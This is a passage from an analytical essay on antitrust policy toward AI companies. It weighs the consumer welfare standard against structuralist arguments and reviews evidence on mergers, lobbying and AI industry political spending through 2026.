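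In 1978 Bork wanted to confine antitrust to agreements that only fix prices or divide markets, mergers that left one or two firms, and a few kinds of exclusion, mainly the abuse of government processes. Herbert Hovenkamp traces these conclusions to Bork's disbelief in oligopoly theory, which explains how a few firms can keep prices high without a formal agreement, and to his willingness to presume unproven efficiencies. Neither follows from a concern for buyers. The 2010 merger guidelines also judged mergers by their effect on buyers, yet they treated high concentration as a serious concern and required firms to prove any savings they claimed.

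Post-Chicago economists, who use newer models of oligopoly and exclusion, apply the same standard but favor more enforcement than Bork did. Bork himself moved somewhat toward their position. Baker notes that Bork later represented Netscape, a browser company that Microsoft had excluded, and concluded that Microsoft had harmed competition.

It is uncertain how much damage the Chicago assumptions did. Herbert Hovenkamp cites an estimate that average markups, the gap between price and cost, rose from 18 percent in 1980 to 67 percent in 2017. He thinks lenient antitrust was very likely one of several causes. Erik Hovenkamp, writing seven years later, reports that most recent research does not attribute the rise to weak enforcement.

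Erik Hovenkamp is right that the consumer welfare standard doesn't logically imply leniency, but in practice it favors harms that a plaintiff can measure. Chapman finds it best suited to costs and benefits that fall on consumers and that economists can demonstrate with data. Chapman also suggests that policymakers who care about other harms, such as political ones, may prefer another standard. A challenge to a merger that economists agree is dangerous may therefore fail in court if the danger concerns a product that nobody has yet invented.

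The consumer welfare standard deliberately excludes political harm. Erik Hovenkamp imagines an eccentric billionaire who uses his wealth to interfere in politics. Breaking up his companies might benefit society, but the standard would not count that benefit. Hovenkamp considers democracy far more important than competition, so he wants laws written specifically to protect it, such as limits on campaign money. Leaving political harm to those laws makes sense if they work, but he concedes that they face constitutional obstacles in the United States.

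### AI harms inside and outside the standard

Within its limits, the standard can address many of the harms that might arise in AI markets. Suppose the firm with the improved service requires hospitals to sign contracts forbidding them to use any other company's AI, and stores their data in a form that no rival can read. These are restraints, so a court can ask what would have happened without them. If rivals would have pushed the price from 100 down to 60, consumer surplus would have been 7,200 instead of 3,200. The firm's conduct has then cost the hospitals 4,000, even though they are far better off than they were with the old service. Customer satisfaction is therefore not a defense if the plaintiff can prove what competition would have brought.

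Lock-in of this kind also weakens the firm's reasons to keep its service accurate, because a dissatisfied hospital cannot easily leave. Chapman adds that a dominant AI firm may innovate less once competitors no longer threaten it. Both harms reduce consumer surplus. Lost innovation is harder to prove, since a court has to put a value on products that don't exist, and AI changes so quickly that several generations of models may be obsolete before trial.

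The standard does not cover most ways of turning wealth into political leverage unless they also hurt a trading partner. If an AI company slants its answers about an election, a court might treat the slant as a loss of quality, but only if a restraint caused it, and readers who liked the slanted answers would have lost no consumer surplus. Neither the company's profit nor the share of tax revenue it pays counts against it.

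Under the consumer welfare standard, an army that buys AI is a buyer like any other. If its supplier excludes rivals and then doubles the price, the army's full loss counts as harm. If the supplier instead keeps the price low and lobbies ministers for a weaker safety law, the army's consumer surplus stays the same, so the standard registers no harm to it as a buyer.

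## The case against size and concentration

Structuralists would worry about the army's supplier even if it kept its price low and lobbied nobody. They don't all worry for the same reason, however. The word "structuralism" covers at least four claims:

- High concentration is good evidence that firms will go on to harm buyers.
- The law should protect the process of competition, whatever happens to prices.
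- Great size is harmful in itself.
- Private economic power threatens self-government.

A person can accept any of these arguments and reject the rest, and they lead to different legal rules. Most of those rules would not restrict a giant company with only a small share of each of its markets.

### Concentration as a warning

The claim about evidence is closest to consumer-welfare antitrust, because it accepts that harm to buyers is what matters. Khan (2016) sets out the reasoning in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*. A handful of large firms can keep prices high together more easily than fifty small ones, often without an explicit agreement. Large firms can also use their position to block newcomers. They have more bargaining power over customers, suppliers and workers, so they can raise prices or let service decline and still make money.

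The Chicago School reversed this account of cause and effect. It argued that if the cheapest way to make a product requires a huge factory, the industry will end up with few firms, and its concentration is a by-product of low costs. Khan notes that Chicago writers also narrowed the idea of an entry barrier to costs that newcomers must pay but established firms did not. On that definition, the expense of training a leading AI model is not a barrier, because the established companies had to pay it too, even though it keeps out newcomers that cannot raise the money.

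The merger presumption puts the claim about evidence into law. Suppose four AI companies each have 25 percent of a market, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. If two of them merge, the index rises by 1,250 points to 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750. Both the rise and the new level exceed the thresholds in the 2023 Merger Guidelines, which are 100 and 1,800, so the agencies would presume the merger unlawful. The merged firm's 50 percent share also exceeds the 30 percent threshold from *Philadelphia National Bank*. If one of the four instead doubles its share by winning customers equally from the other three, the index rises almost as high, to about 3,333, but no presumption applies because there is no merger.

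Where the presumption does apply, it lets officials act early. Khan argues that a test based on price and output delays action until a firm is already using its market power, when competition is much harder to restore.

Early action can also prevent useful concentration. Erik Hovenkamp's example is *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), a Supreme Court case about two organizations that each sold a single license covering the work of thousands of musicians. If 1,000 songwriters licensed their songs separately to 100 broadcasters, they would need 100,000 contracts, compared with 1,100 if everyone dealt with one pool. The pool would replace a thousand independent sellers with a monopoly, yet nearly everyone would gain, including obscure songwriters whom no broadcaster would have approached. The Court declined to condemn the pools as price-fixers. Hovenkamp concludes that a policy of opposing concentration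 for its own sake would have stopped such pools from forming.

The music pools show that concentration is not always harmful. They are a weaker objection to the view that concentration is evidence of harm, because evidence can mislead in a particular case and the merger presumption lets firms show that it has. Both pools also operated under court orders, negotiated with the Department of Justice, that restricted how they could use their power.

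### Competition as a process

Khan goes beyond the claim about evidence by arguing that antitrust should promote competitive markets rather than welfare. She would begin by examining whether power is spread widely enough to keep a market competitive, looking at barriers to entry, conflicts of interest, gatekeepers that others cannot avoid, control of data, and bargaining power. She does not claim that a market's structure determines everything firms do in it.

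If a firm shuts out its rivals but never raises its price, someone who treats concentration only as evidence of likely harm would have to admit that the warning was wrong. Khan would still object, because nobody could easily stop the firm if it decided to raise it.

Judge Learned Hand reasoned similarly in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), the *Alcoa* opinion that Bork attacked. Alcoa supplied more than 90 percent of the new aluminum ingot sold in the United States. Yet its profits had averaged only about 10 percent a year on its capital over half a century, and the threat of imports had probably held its prices down. Hand replied that a modest profit did not prove that prices were as low as they could be. He argued that rivals who know the trade will notice savings that customers cannot see, and that "immunity from competition is a narcotic". He added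 that Congress had not tried to separate good trusts from bad ones, because courts could not constantly supervise a monopolist's conduct.

In *Alcoa*, the decision that structuralists most like to quote, Judge Learned Hand made an exception for a firm that outlasts its competitors through skill, foresight and industry. He thought it would be unfair to urge firms to compete and then punish the winner. An AI company that became a monopolist only by making a better product would therefore have a good defense even under *Alcoa*.

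### The argument about Amazon

Khan uses Amazon to show how a firm can gain a commanding position while delighting its customers. She starts with the company's preference for growth over profit. By 2015, Amazon had annual revenue of $107 billion and, by some estimates, handled 46 percent of online shopping. But it lost money throughout its first seven years, and its highest annual profit was less than 1 percent of its sales. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, had told shareholders from the start that growth would come first because the business depended on scale. Investors approved, and at one point Amazon's shares traded at more than 900 times its earnings.

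A company with such patient investors can afford to sell at a loss for years. Lawyers call this predatory pricing if the aim is to drive out rivals, and courts once condemned it readily. In *Utah Pie* (1967), which Khan recounts, a local company sued larger companies that had undercut it in Salt Lake City's frozen-pie market. Its share had fallen from 66.5 to 45.3 percent, so the price war had made the market less concentrated. The Supreme Court still ruled for the local company. Bork complained that the Court had punished the defendants for competing, and his complaint is hard to dispute on these facts.

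The Court later made such claims much harder to win. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the cigarette maker Liggett sold generic cigarettes for about 30 percent less than branded ones. It accused a competitor, Brown & Williamson, of selling generics at a loss to make Liggett raise its prices, so that fewer smokers would switch from expensive brands. A jury believed Liggett, but the trial judge overrode the verdict and the Supreme Court agreed with the judge. A plaintiff must now prove that the defendant priced below cost and was likely to recoup its losses later by keeping prices above the competitive level.

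The calculation of whether a company can recover its losses from underpricing includes interest. Suppose an AI company loses $100 million in each of two years by underpricing its service, after which its rivals give up. At an interest rate of 10 percent, its losses come to $210 million. If it can then earn $50 million a year more than it would under competition, it needs six years of high prices to recover them with interest. If new rivals would arrive after three years, the scheme would lose money and a court should reject the claim.

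Khan objects that the *Brooke Group* test assumes a predator's only goal is to profit directly from higher prices. Investors may reward a company for its market position long before it earns a profit. The company may also recover its losses from suppliers or in another line of business, and a court that examines only the original product will miss this. The test also would not count political gains. If the AI company's low prices made government ministries dependent on it, and it then obtained a weaker safety law, that law would compensate it well for its losses even if it never raised a price.

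Her main example of below-cost pricing is Amazon's sale of bestselling e-books. She argues that the Department of Justice failed to find predation because it defined the market too broadly and ignored Amazon's ability to recover its losses by charging publishers higher fees. Atkinson and Ward (2023), in *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform*, reply that e-book selling is a two-sided market, in which a firm serves two groups and at least one cares how many of the other take part. Uber, for instance, charges drivers but not passengers to use its platform, because drivers will not join a service without passengers. Cheap e-books brought in readers whom publishers wanted to reach. Atkinson and Ward also point out that many competitors entered the market in those years and very few left, which one would not expect if predation had succeeded.

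Atkinson and Ward's reply shows that a price below cost is not enough to distinguish predation from an ordinary way to build a platform. Khan's proposal to presume predation whenever a dominant platform sells below cost would therefore risk many false alarms. But they have less of an answer to her concern about position. A company can attract readers and publishers by fair means and still become the gatekeeper between them.

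They make a similar case about Amazon's purchase of Quidsi, the owner of the online shop Diapers.com, after a price war. Competition requires newcomers to survive as well as to enter. The rise of Diapers.com showed that newcomers could get into online retail, and parents could always buy diapers in ordinary shops, but Quidsi did not last as an independent competitor.

The last part of Khan's argument concerns infrastructure that a company's rivals need. Independent sellers reach customers through Amazon's Marketplace, where Amazon also sells its own goods. According to Khan, Amazon negotiated such large discounts from delivery companies that those companies raised their rates for everyone else. Many sellers then turned to Amazon's own warehouse and delivery service and came to depend on their biggest competitor. Amazon could also see which of their products sold well and offer its own versions.

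Khan compares this kind of conflict of interest to a flour mill that owns a bakery and can overcharge or refuse to supply other bakers. The Chicago School replied that a monopoly miller can already charge bakers as much as the bread market will bear, so it gains nothing by taking over the bakeries unless it can bake more cheaply. This argument holds only if every loaf needs a fixed amount of flour. It also assumes that no baker will ever open a mill, whereas a platform's large sellers may be the firms most likely to build a competing platform.

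Atkinson and Ward argue that Amazon has good reason to treat its sellers well, because shoppers would leave if the sellers did. They add that ordinary retailers also study sales data to decide what to stock, and that competing platforms and delivery companies have expanded their own services. Hovenkamp agrees about the data, arguing that it mostly shows which products are popular and that the public benefits when more firms offer them.

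Khan's argument leads to a rule separating platforms from commerce. A company that runs a dominant platform for outside sellers could not also run a dominant shop that competes with them. As an alternative, she suggests regulating platforms as common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair terms, as railways do. Hovenkamp warns that a separation policy would stop Nintendo from making Mario games for its consoles and Amazon from selling Amazon-branded goods, and that iPhone and Android users could no longer get Apple's or Google's apps from the stores those companies run. A rule limited to dominant platforms might well spare Nintendo, but it would still remove Apple's and Google's apps from their own stores.

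Hovenkamp would rather punish platforms that actually exclude rivals, and thinks antitrust should do this more often. Courts would then have to detect favoritism in ranking software in each case. Separation avoids that work by removing a platform's motive to favor its own products. The choice would matter for an AI company that sold its model to other software firms while competing with them for the same customers, since it could see what they built and set the price of the model they built it with.

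### Size as a harm in itself

This reasoning does not condemn a company merely for being large. Brandeis came closer to doing so, although his objection was partly economic. He believed that the steel trust of his day gained its position by buying up plants, ore and transport, not by being more efficient. If big firms are no more efficient than smaller ones, limiting their size does the public very little harm. The law professor Tim Wu took the title of his book *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) from Brandeis. Hovenkamp cites the book for the view that large companies and concentrated markets are inherently a problem.

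Hand had some sympathy with this view. In *Alcoa*, he wrote that Congress had wanted to preserve small units of industry "in spite of possible cost", and that people might prefer a country of independent producers to one in which most workers take orders from a few. But he described this goal as one purpose of a law against monopoly, and did not hold that a large company with modest market shares was breaking that law.

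Justice William O. Douglas went further in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1948 *Columbia Steel* decision. Five justices had allowed United States Steel, which made about a third of the country's rolled steel, to buy a West Coast company that turned steel into finished structures. The smaller company bought only a little over 3 percent of the rolled steel sold in its region. The majority noted that United States Steel's share of national production had fallen from 50.1 percent in 1901 to 30.4 percent in 1946. Douglas, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the company was "big enough". He might have let an independent western steelmaker make the same purchase, so his objection was largely to the buyer's size, though he also pointed out that United States Steel held more than half of the Pacific Coast's capacity.

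Douglas called it irrelevant that the directors of United States Steel were "respectable and social minded", because he believed nobody outside an elected government should have so much power over the economy. A limit that ignores motives could apply just as well to an AI-run firm whose aims nobody can verify.

The usual structuralist rules would not impose such a limit. If the company in the earlier example, which has 5 percent of each of forty markets and annual sales of $20 billion, merged with another that has 5 percent of the same markets, their combined sales would be $40 billion. But the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise by only 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 points in each market, half of what the presumption requires. If their markets did not overlap, the index would not rise at all. Neither company runs a dominant platform, so a separation rule would not apply either. Only a cap on size would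 apply, such as the hypothetical cap of $30 billion in annual sales that the table assumes.

| Event | Merger presumption | Platform separation | Cap on sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of four equal firms merge | Presumed unlawful | Does not apply | Applies only above $30 billion |
| Two forty-market companies merge | No presumption | Does not apply | Unlawful |
| A forty-market company doubles its sales without a merger | Does not apply | Does not apply | Unlawful |
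| A dominant platform competes with its own sellers | Does not apply | Unlawful | Applies only above $30 billion |

Zephyr Teachout has proposed legal limits of this kind in a 2014 manuscript and in her book *Break 'Em Up* (2020), both of which Hovenkamp cites. Such limits would also leave gaps. A sales cap would not cover the island ferry, whose passengers have no alternative, or a company whose free AI assistant answered most of a country's political questions but earned little.

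Hovenkamp objects that limits on size would discourage investment. Suppose a new kind of AI costs $1.5 billion to develop and has a one in five chance of earning $10 billion. The expected return is $2 billion, so the project is worthwhile. If a size cap limits the earnings to $6 billion, the expected return falls to $1.2 billion and nobody will pay for the research. Merger presumptions discourage investment much less, because a firm can still grow to any size by winning customers.

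The damage would depend on how the cap worked. If a company that reached the cap had to split, and its shareholders received shares in both halves, they would lose only the value of keeping the halves together. That value could be large in AI, where one expensive model can serve many markets. Hovenkamp points out that scale lowers prices or raises quality in some industries, where Brandeis's belief that bigness brings little efficiency does not hold.

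### Private power and self-government

When Congress debated the Sherman Act in 1890, Senator John Sherman said that a people who would not endure a king in politics should not endure one over the necessities of life. Khan reads the debates as evidence that Congress feared concentrated power more than high prices. One of her reasons is that prices were generally steady or falling at the time.

Teachout and Khan (2014) argue in *Market Structure and Political Law* that large companies do some of the same things as governments. They set policy, tax, and regulate markets, and they also exercise a further kind of power that the article calls "dominance". In their example, Bank of America and Exxon govern people's lives in a way that the local ice cream shop does not. On this view, a platform that takes a commission on every sale and writes the rules for its sellers has political power even if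 it never contacts an official.

The idea that a large firm governs when it sets terms for others is broader than political leverage. A commission charged to sellers can burden them heavily and still leave the government free to act. Teachout and Khan want officials to consider a wider range of laws, and their comparison with governing supports that. But by this standard almost every large firm has political power, so the idea is not much help in identifying the dangerous ones.

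Robert Pitofsky, a law professor who later chaired the FTC, defended a more cautious position. Pitofsky (1979), in *The Political Content of Antitrust*, named three political concerns: that concentrated economic power would breed antidemocratic pressures, that a few private decision-makers would control everyone's welfare, and that an economy dominated by giant companies would lead the state to take control of it. He saw little risk of the third in 1979, but he warned that new technology might create fierce pressure toward concentration, and he wanted the law to be ready.

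Pitofsky imagined a merger between General Motors and IBM during a wave of mergers among the country's largest companies. An economist would check whether either firm bought from the other or might have entered its market, and would perhaps find nothing wrong. Pitofsky thought this could not be the whole inquiry. Yet he insisted that economic aims come first, that the law tolerate a monopoly won purely by efficiency, and that antitrust not shelter small firms from competition. He wanted political concerns to influence where lawmakers and courts draw general lines, such as the market share at which a merger becomes suspect. In an individual case, those concerns might at most break a tie.

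Hovenkamp doubts that splitting up large firms would reduce their influence, because the pieces could lobby together through a trade association, as many small firms already do. Pitofsky had answered this by comparing political alliances to cartels, which tend to fall apart because their members want different things. The comparison is plausible, but it needs evidence about how firms lobby, and Pitofsky acknowledged that in 1979 there was almost none.

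Even if economic power does become political power, someone has to decide how much prosperity to give up to prevent it. Suppose a merger would save buyers $200 million a year but also give the merged company more political influence. Structuralists don't say how to weigh one against the other. Hovenkamp asks how many breakups it would take to make democracy safe, and which contracts courts would have to forbid. He sees no way to answer, so he regards the protection of democracy as a "blank check" that would let enforcers justify anything. He compares using antitrust for this purpose to a city dealing with speeding near a school by banning every car that can go faster than 25 miles an hour.

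Vaheesan (2018), in *The Twilight of the Technocrats' Monopoly on Antitrust?*, replies that consumer welfare is a political choice too. Markets depend on property law, contract law and corporate charters, which governments create, so no neutral starting point exists. Even a judge who cares only about consumers must choose between low prices now and better products later. Vaheesan wants elected representatives to make such choices openly. He also argues that Congress could weigh democracy against prices once and write clear rules, so courts would not have to do it in every case. Those rules would leave officials less room for favoritism than today's vague standards do.

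Pitofsky adds that the economic approach is less exact than its defenders suggest. When the sixth and eighth largest firms in a market of ten merge, they may challenge the leaders more effectively or make collusion easier, and economists cannot reliably tell which. A later essay, *The Chicago School and the Forgotten Political Dimension of Antitrust Law*, also concludes that courts could take political considerations into account in a predictable way.

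These replies refute the idea that consumer welfare is a neutral default, but they only partly answer the complaint about a blank check. A published cap of $30 billion would leave enforcers little discretion, since an accountant could tell whether a company had exceeded it. But Congress would then have the discretion, and it would need a reason to choose $30 billion over $300 billion, which none of these writers gives.

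Congress might also have to justify limits on size and concentration on economic rather than political grounds. The Supreme Court has held that the government may not restrict some people's speech to strengthen the voices of others, and Hovenkamp expects it to be equally hostile to an antitrust rule meant to reduce companies' political influence. Lawmakers could defend a merger presumption on economic grounds because concentration is some evidence of harm to buyers. It would be much harder to defend a size cap that way when a company has 5 percent of each of forty markets.

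## Whether economic power becomes political power

Structuralists argue that consumer-welfare antitrust ignores the danger that firms will turn economic power into political power. This argument supports their test only if firms do this and if size or concentration helps predict it. In 2017 the economist Luigi Zingales described the danger as a "Medici vicious circle", after the dynasty that controlled Florence. A firm uses its wealth to win political favors, which make it wealthier and able to win more. An AI company might lobby for a licensing law that only large companies can afford to comply with, then spend the resulting profits on keeping the law in force.

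In *Testing Political Antitrust*, McCarty and Shahshahani (2023) complain that the decades-long debate over whether economic power becomes political power had almost no data behind it. They set out to supply some from lobbying records, because American businesses spend far more on lobbying than on campaign contributions and because earlier research found that lobbying brings policy benefits to the firms that pay for it. A study of mergers published a year later seems at first to contradict theirs.

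### Why a merger might lead to more lobbying

A law that protects an industry helps every firm in it, including those that didn't lobby for it, so each firm is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. Tim Wu argues that concentration weakens this temptation, because a firm's contribution matters more when it is one of three firms than when it is one of three hundred.

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, add a second reason: competitors lose part of the gain from any political favor by competing with each other. In their model, demand is P = A + R − Q, where P is the price, Q is total units sold and A reflects market size. R is the effect of regulation that favors the established firms, such as a tariff on imports or a rule that keeps newcomers out. Each unit costs 1 to make.

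Let A be 11. Without a favorable rule, R is 0, and a monopolist earns the most, 25, by selling 5 units at a price of 6. Two rivals, each choosing how much to sell given what the other sells, together sell 6.7 units at 4.3 and earn 22.2. If a new rule raises R to 2, the monopolist sells 6 units at 7 and earns 36, while the two rivals together sell 8 units at 5 and earn 32. The same calculation works for ten rivals.

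| Firms in the market | Total profit without the rule | Total profit with the rule | Value of the rule to the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 3.6 |

The monopolist would pay up to 11 for the rule, while the two rivals together would pay only up to 9.8. If there were very many firms, the rule would be worth almost nothing to them, because competition would eliminate the extra profit.

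The amount of lobbying depends on the official who sets R. Cowgill and colleagues assume that the official would prefer to grant no favors, and that the firms must make up for whatever harm the official sees in granting them. If that harm equals R², the two rivals spend 8.2 on lobbying and obtain an R of about 2.9, while a monopolist spends 11.1 and obtains 3.3. The merger therefore increases lobbying by more than a third and produces a more generous rule.

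A merger can also determine whether a firm lobbies at all, because opening a lobbying office has an upfront cost. Each of the two rivals gains 4.9 when R rises to 2. If an office cost 6, neither rival would open one for its own benefit, but the merged firm might.

These results depend on the assumption that all the firms want the same rule. Cowgill and colleagues acknowledge that if a market leader and a challenger lobby against each other, a merger between them would end the fight and could reduce lobbying. We therefore cannot tell from theory whether mergers increase or reduce lobbying.

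### What happened after American mergers

Cowgill and colleagues tested whether mergers increase lobbying, using data on companies listed in the United States from 1999 to 2017. A merged firm would naturally lobby more than either company did alone, so they compared its lobbying with the two companies' combined lobbying before the merger. They also adjusted for total revenue so that they would not mistake ordinary growth for an effect of the merger.

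The study used two methods. The first compared each group of companies before and after its merger, allowing for trends in its industry. The second used the fact that mergers come in waves across the economy, and that some kinds of company are more exposed to a wave than others. The second method helps to separate the effect of merging from cases where a company expecting a fight over a new law decides both to merge and to lobby. It could still mislead if a wave began with a political change, such as deregulation.

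Both methods produced similar estimates. After an average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15 to 35 percent of what merging firms typically spent. The increase was larger when the companies were large and when they came from the same industry. Campaign contributions through corporate political action committees rose by only $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, and this increase was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

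The effect of mergers on first-time lobbying may matter more in the long run. Only 8 percent of the companies lobbied at the start of the period. A merger raised the chance that a company would set up its first in-house lobbying operation by about two percentage points, and companies that did so then lobbied in 87 percent of the remaining half-years. Trade associations in the affected industries also became more active.

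Companies might have been lobbying to get the merger approved, or defending themselves because their new size had made them a target. Cowgill and colleagues checked for both and found little sign of either, so their evidence that mergers lead to more lobbying is fairly strong. But $180,000 is a small sum for a large company, and companies that lobby more don't necessarily get more of what they want.

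### Comparing whole industries

McCarty and Shahshahani studied the same years but asked whether lobbying is more concentrated in concentrated industries. They assembled nearly a million records of federal lobbying by more than 42,000 participants. If structuralists were right, when a few firms dominated an industry's sales, they should also have dominated its lobbying.

They found that the two kinds of concentration were negatively correlated, significantly so in some versions of the analysis. Concentrated industries did not spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying, contrary to what Wu's argument about coordination would predict. In an average year, only about 39 of the 100 firms with the most revenue were also among the 100 biggest spenders on lobbying. Firms lobbied more as they grew, but less than in proportion to their growth, and the leading firms in a sector did not differ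 from the rest in this respect.

Small firms evidently do lobby together. Hovenkamp notes that four of the five biggest lobbyists in these records were trade associations. The second biggest was the National Association of Realtors, whose industry has a great many small businesses. This casts doubt on Pitofsky's hope that political alliances would fall apart as cartels do, at least in industries whose members agree on what they want from the government.

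The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Suppose a farming industry with thousands of firms spends $50 million a year on lobbying because its income depends on subsidies, while three software companies together spend $10 million. Two of the software companies merge, and the industry's lobbying rises to $12 million. Tracking the software industry over time would show a 20 percent increase after the merger, while comparing the two industries would show that the concentrated one lobbies much less. Hovenkamp reconciles the studies similarly, and suggests that a firm's incentive to lobby depends mainly on how much it could gain from a change in the law.

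The level of concentration in an industry is therefore a poor sign of its political activity. A merger that increases concentration is a better sign, especially when both companies are large and compete with each other, but still a modest one. This supports structuralists' existing presumption against such mergers more than it supports a general suspicion of concentrated markets.

Absolute size better predicts how much a single company will spend, but the relationship between size and spending suggests that a breakup could increase total lobbying. Suppose a company with ten times the revenue of another does three times as much lobbying. If the government split the larger company into ten equal parts, each part would do a third as much lobbying as the original, and the total would more than triple. The parts might want different things, though, in which case their lobbying could cancel out.

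McCarty and Shahshahani take their results as evidence against Teachout and Khan's claim that large companies have influence out of proportion to their size. But a very large company could have far too much influence even if that influence were only proportionate to its size, because an official under pressure from the company cares about how much it can spend, not how that sum compares with its revenue.

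### AI money in Washington and at the polls

Both datasets end in 2017, before AI companies mattered much in politics. Their lobbying has since grown quickly from a low base. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, gives figures for the first half of 2026. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years.

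Lobbying spending kept growing in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year before, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, so the companies have more at stake than they did a few years ago. That fits Hovenkamp's explanation better than one based on concentration.

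These are small sums for such companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. It also counts a much larger sum, more than $180 million, that AI companies, their executives and their investors gave ahead of the November 2026 elections to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates.

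Much of the election money came from individuals. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the biggest network of AI super PACs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its main donors. An antitrust remedy would not easily limit such donations. If a court split OpenAI in two, its shareholders would own both halves and could give as much as before.

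The industry is also divided. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic congressional primary campaign of Alex Bores, who co-authored New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

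Cowgill and colleagues' prediction could reverse in this case. If one owner had controlled both networks, it would have had no reason to spend $23 million on both sides of the same race. Political spending would have fallen as political power became more concentrated, which would have wrongly reassured anyone using spending as a warning sign. The dispute also supports keeping AI companies separate, since a company that wants weaker rules then faces an opponent with comparable resources and expertise. But rivals would not check each other where their interests coincide, such as on subsidies for computing or limits on liability.

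The money achieved little in the elections. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election was $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Her opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the campaign-finance experts he interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI was.

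Such spending is meant to influence lawmakers as well as to win elections. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how the cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI groups copied, gives money to candidates who are certain to win. Its main network backed the winner in all 74 races with a clear or likely favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The safe donations reward loyalty, while the attacks on opponents frighten other lawmakers. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may hesitate to sponsor an AI bill, and election results would not show that effect. White adds that the 2026 losses have weakened the fear on which this influence depends.

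### When governments and voters prevailed

AI companies had seemed to do better with the president than with voters. They gave millions of dollars to Donald Trump's inauguration, and Campaign Legal Center believes the industry's early spending on his administration bought clear influence over policy. But the administration turned against the industry in 2026. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes companies shaken by the change after they had relied heavily on the president to leave them alone.

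An executive order in June called for companies to voluntarily show the government leading models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department went further and used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

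Voters were at least as firm. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict building data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Only one town voted in favor of data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). In Texas, the winning Senate candidate had promised to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. A projection cited in Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) puts the cost of that exemption at almost $3.3 billion.

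These cases are strong evidence that AI companies had not captured American government in 2026, since a department was willing to take a company's best products off the market for nearly three weeks. The data center votes are weaker evidence about political power in general, because they concerned buildings that neighbors can see. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports worries about electricity costs and local control. Few people would turn out to vote on a clause about who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake, though the clause could be worth more to the industry than any single data center.

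The Texas exemption also shows how much one favorable rule can be worth. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, barely 1 percent of the exemption's projected cost. Federal lobbying did not produce the state exemption, so the comparison is only one of scale. Still, it suggests that a small lobbying budget is weak evidence that a company has little influence.

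### When politicians capture firms

The export-control order also supports a different argument against concentration, that large firms are easier for politicians to capture. If a few companies served nearly everyone, a president who wanted AI assistants to avoid an embarrassing subject would need to pressure only those companies. With three hundred suppliers, some would refuse, and customers could move to them. A large company also has more to lose from a canceled contract, a blocked merger or a delayed license, so it may comply without an explicit threat.

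The legal basis of the new AI policy makes this more plausible. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June executive order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A company that depends on an official's goodwill has reason to please that official on matters unrelated to safety.

Firms and policymakers can also influence each other. Cowgill and colleagues describe a model by Callander and co-authors in which a policymaker deliberately protects the leading firm from competition, and innovation suffers. It would be hard to tell which had captured the other, and the arrangement could be very stable because neither would want to end it.

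This argument supports structuralism only up to a point. Concentration makes firms easier to intimidate, but it also makes them easier to regulate for good reasons. If a model turned out to help people make biological weapons, officials could respond more easily if they had only a few companies to contact. And splitting up firms would not protect them from a government with enough legal power to threaten each of them.

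Officials can use antitrust to intimidate companies. In 2016 Trump said that Amazon had "a huge antitrust problem" and complained that its founder, Jeff Bezos, was using his newspaper, the *Washington Post*, to keep politicians from taxing the company properly. If the law let officials act against any firm with too much political influence, they could base a case on such a complaint. McCarty and Shahshahani cite Carl Shapiro's warning that letting the agencies consider political power in merger reviews could lead to corruption. Clear rules of the kind Vaheesan wants would carry much less risk of this abuse.

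### Whether political-activity law is the better tool

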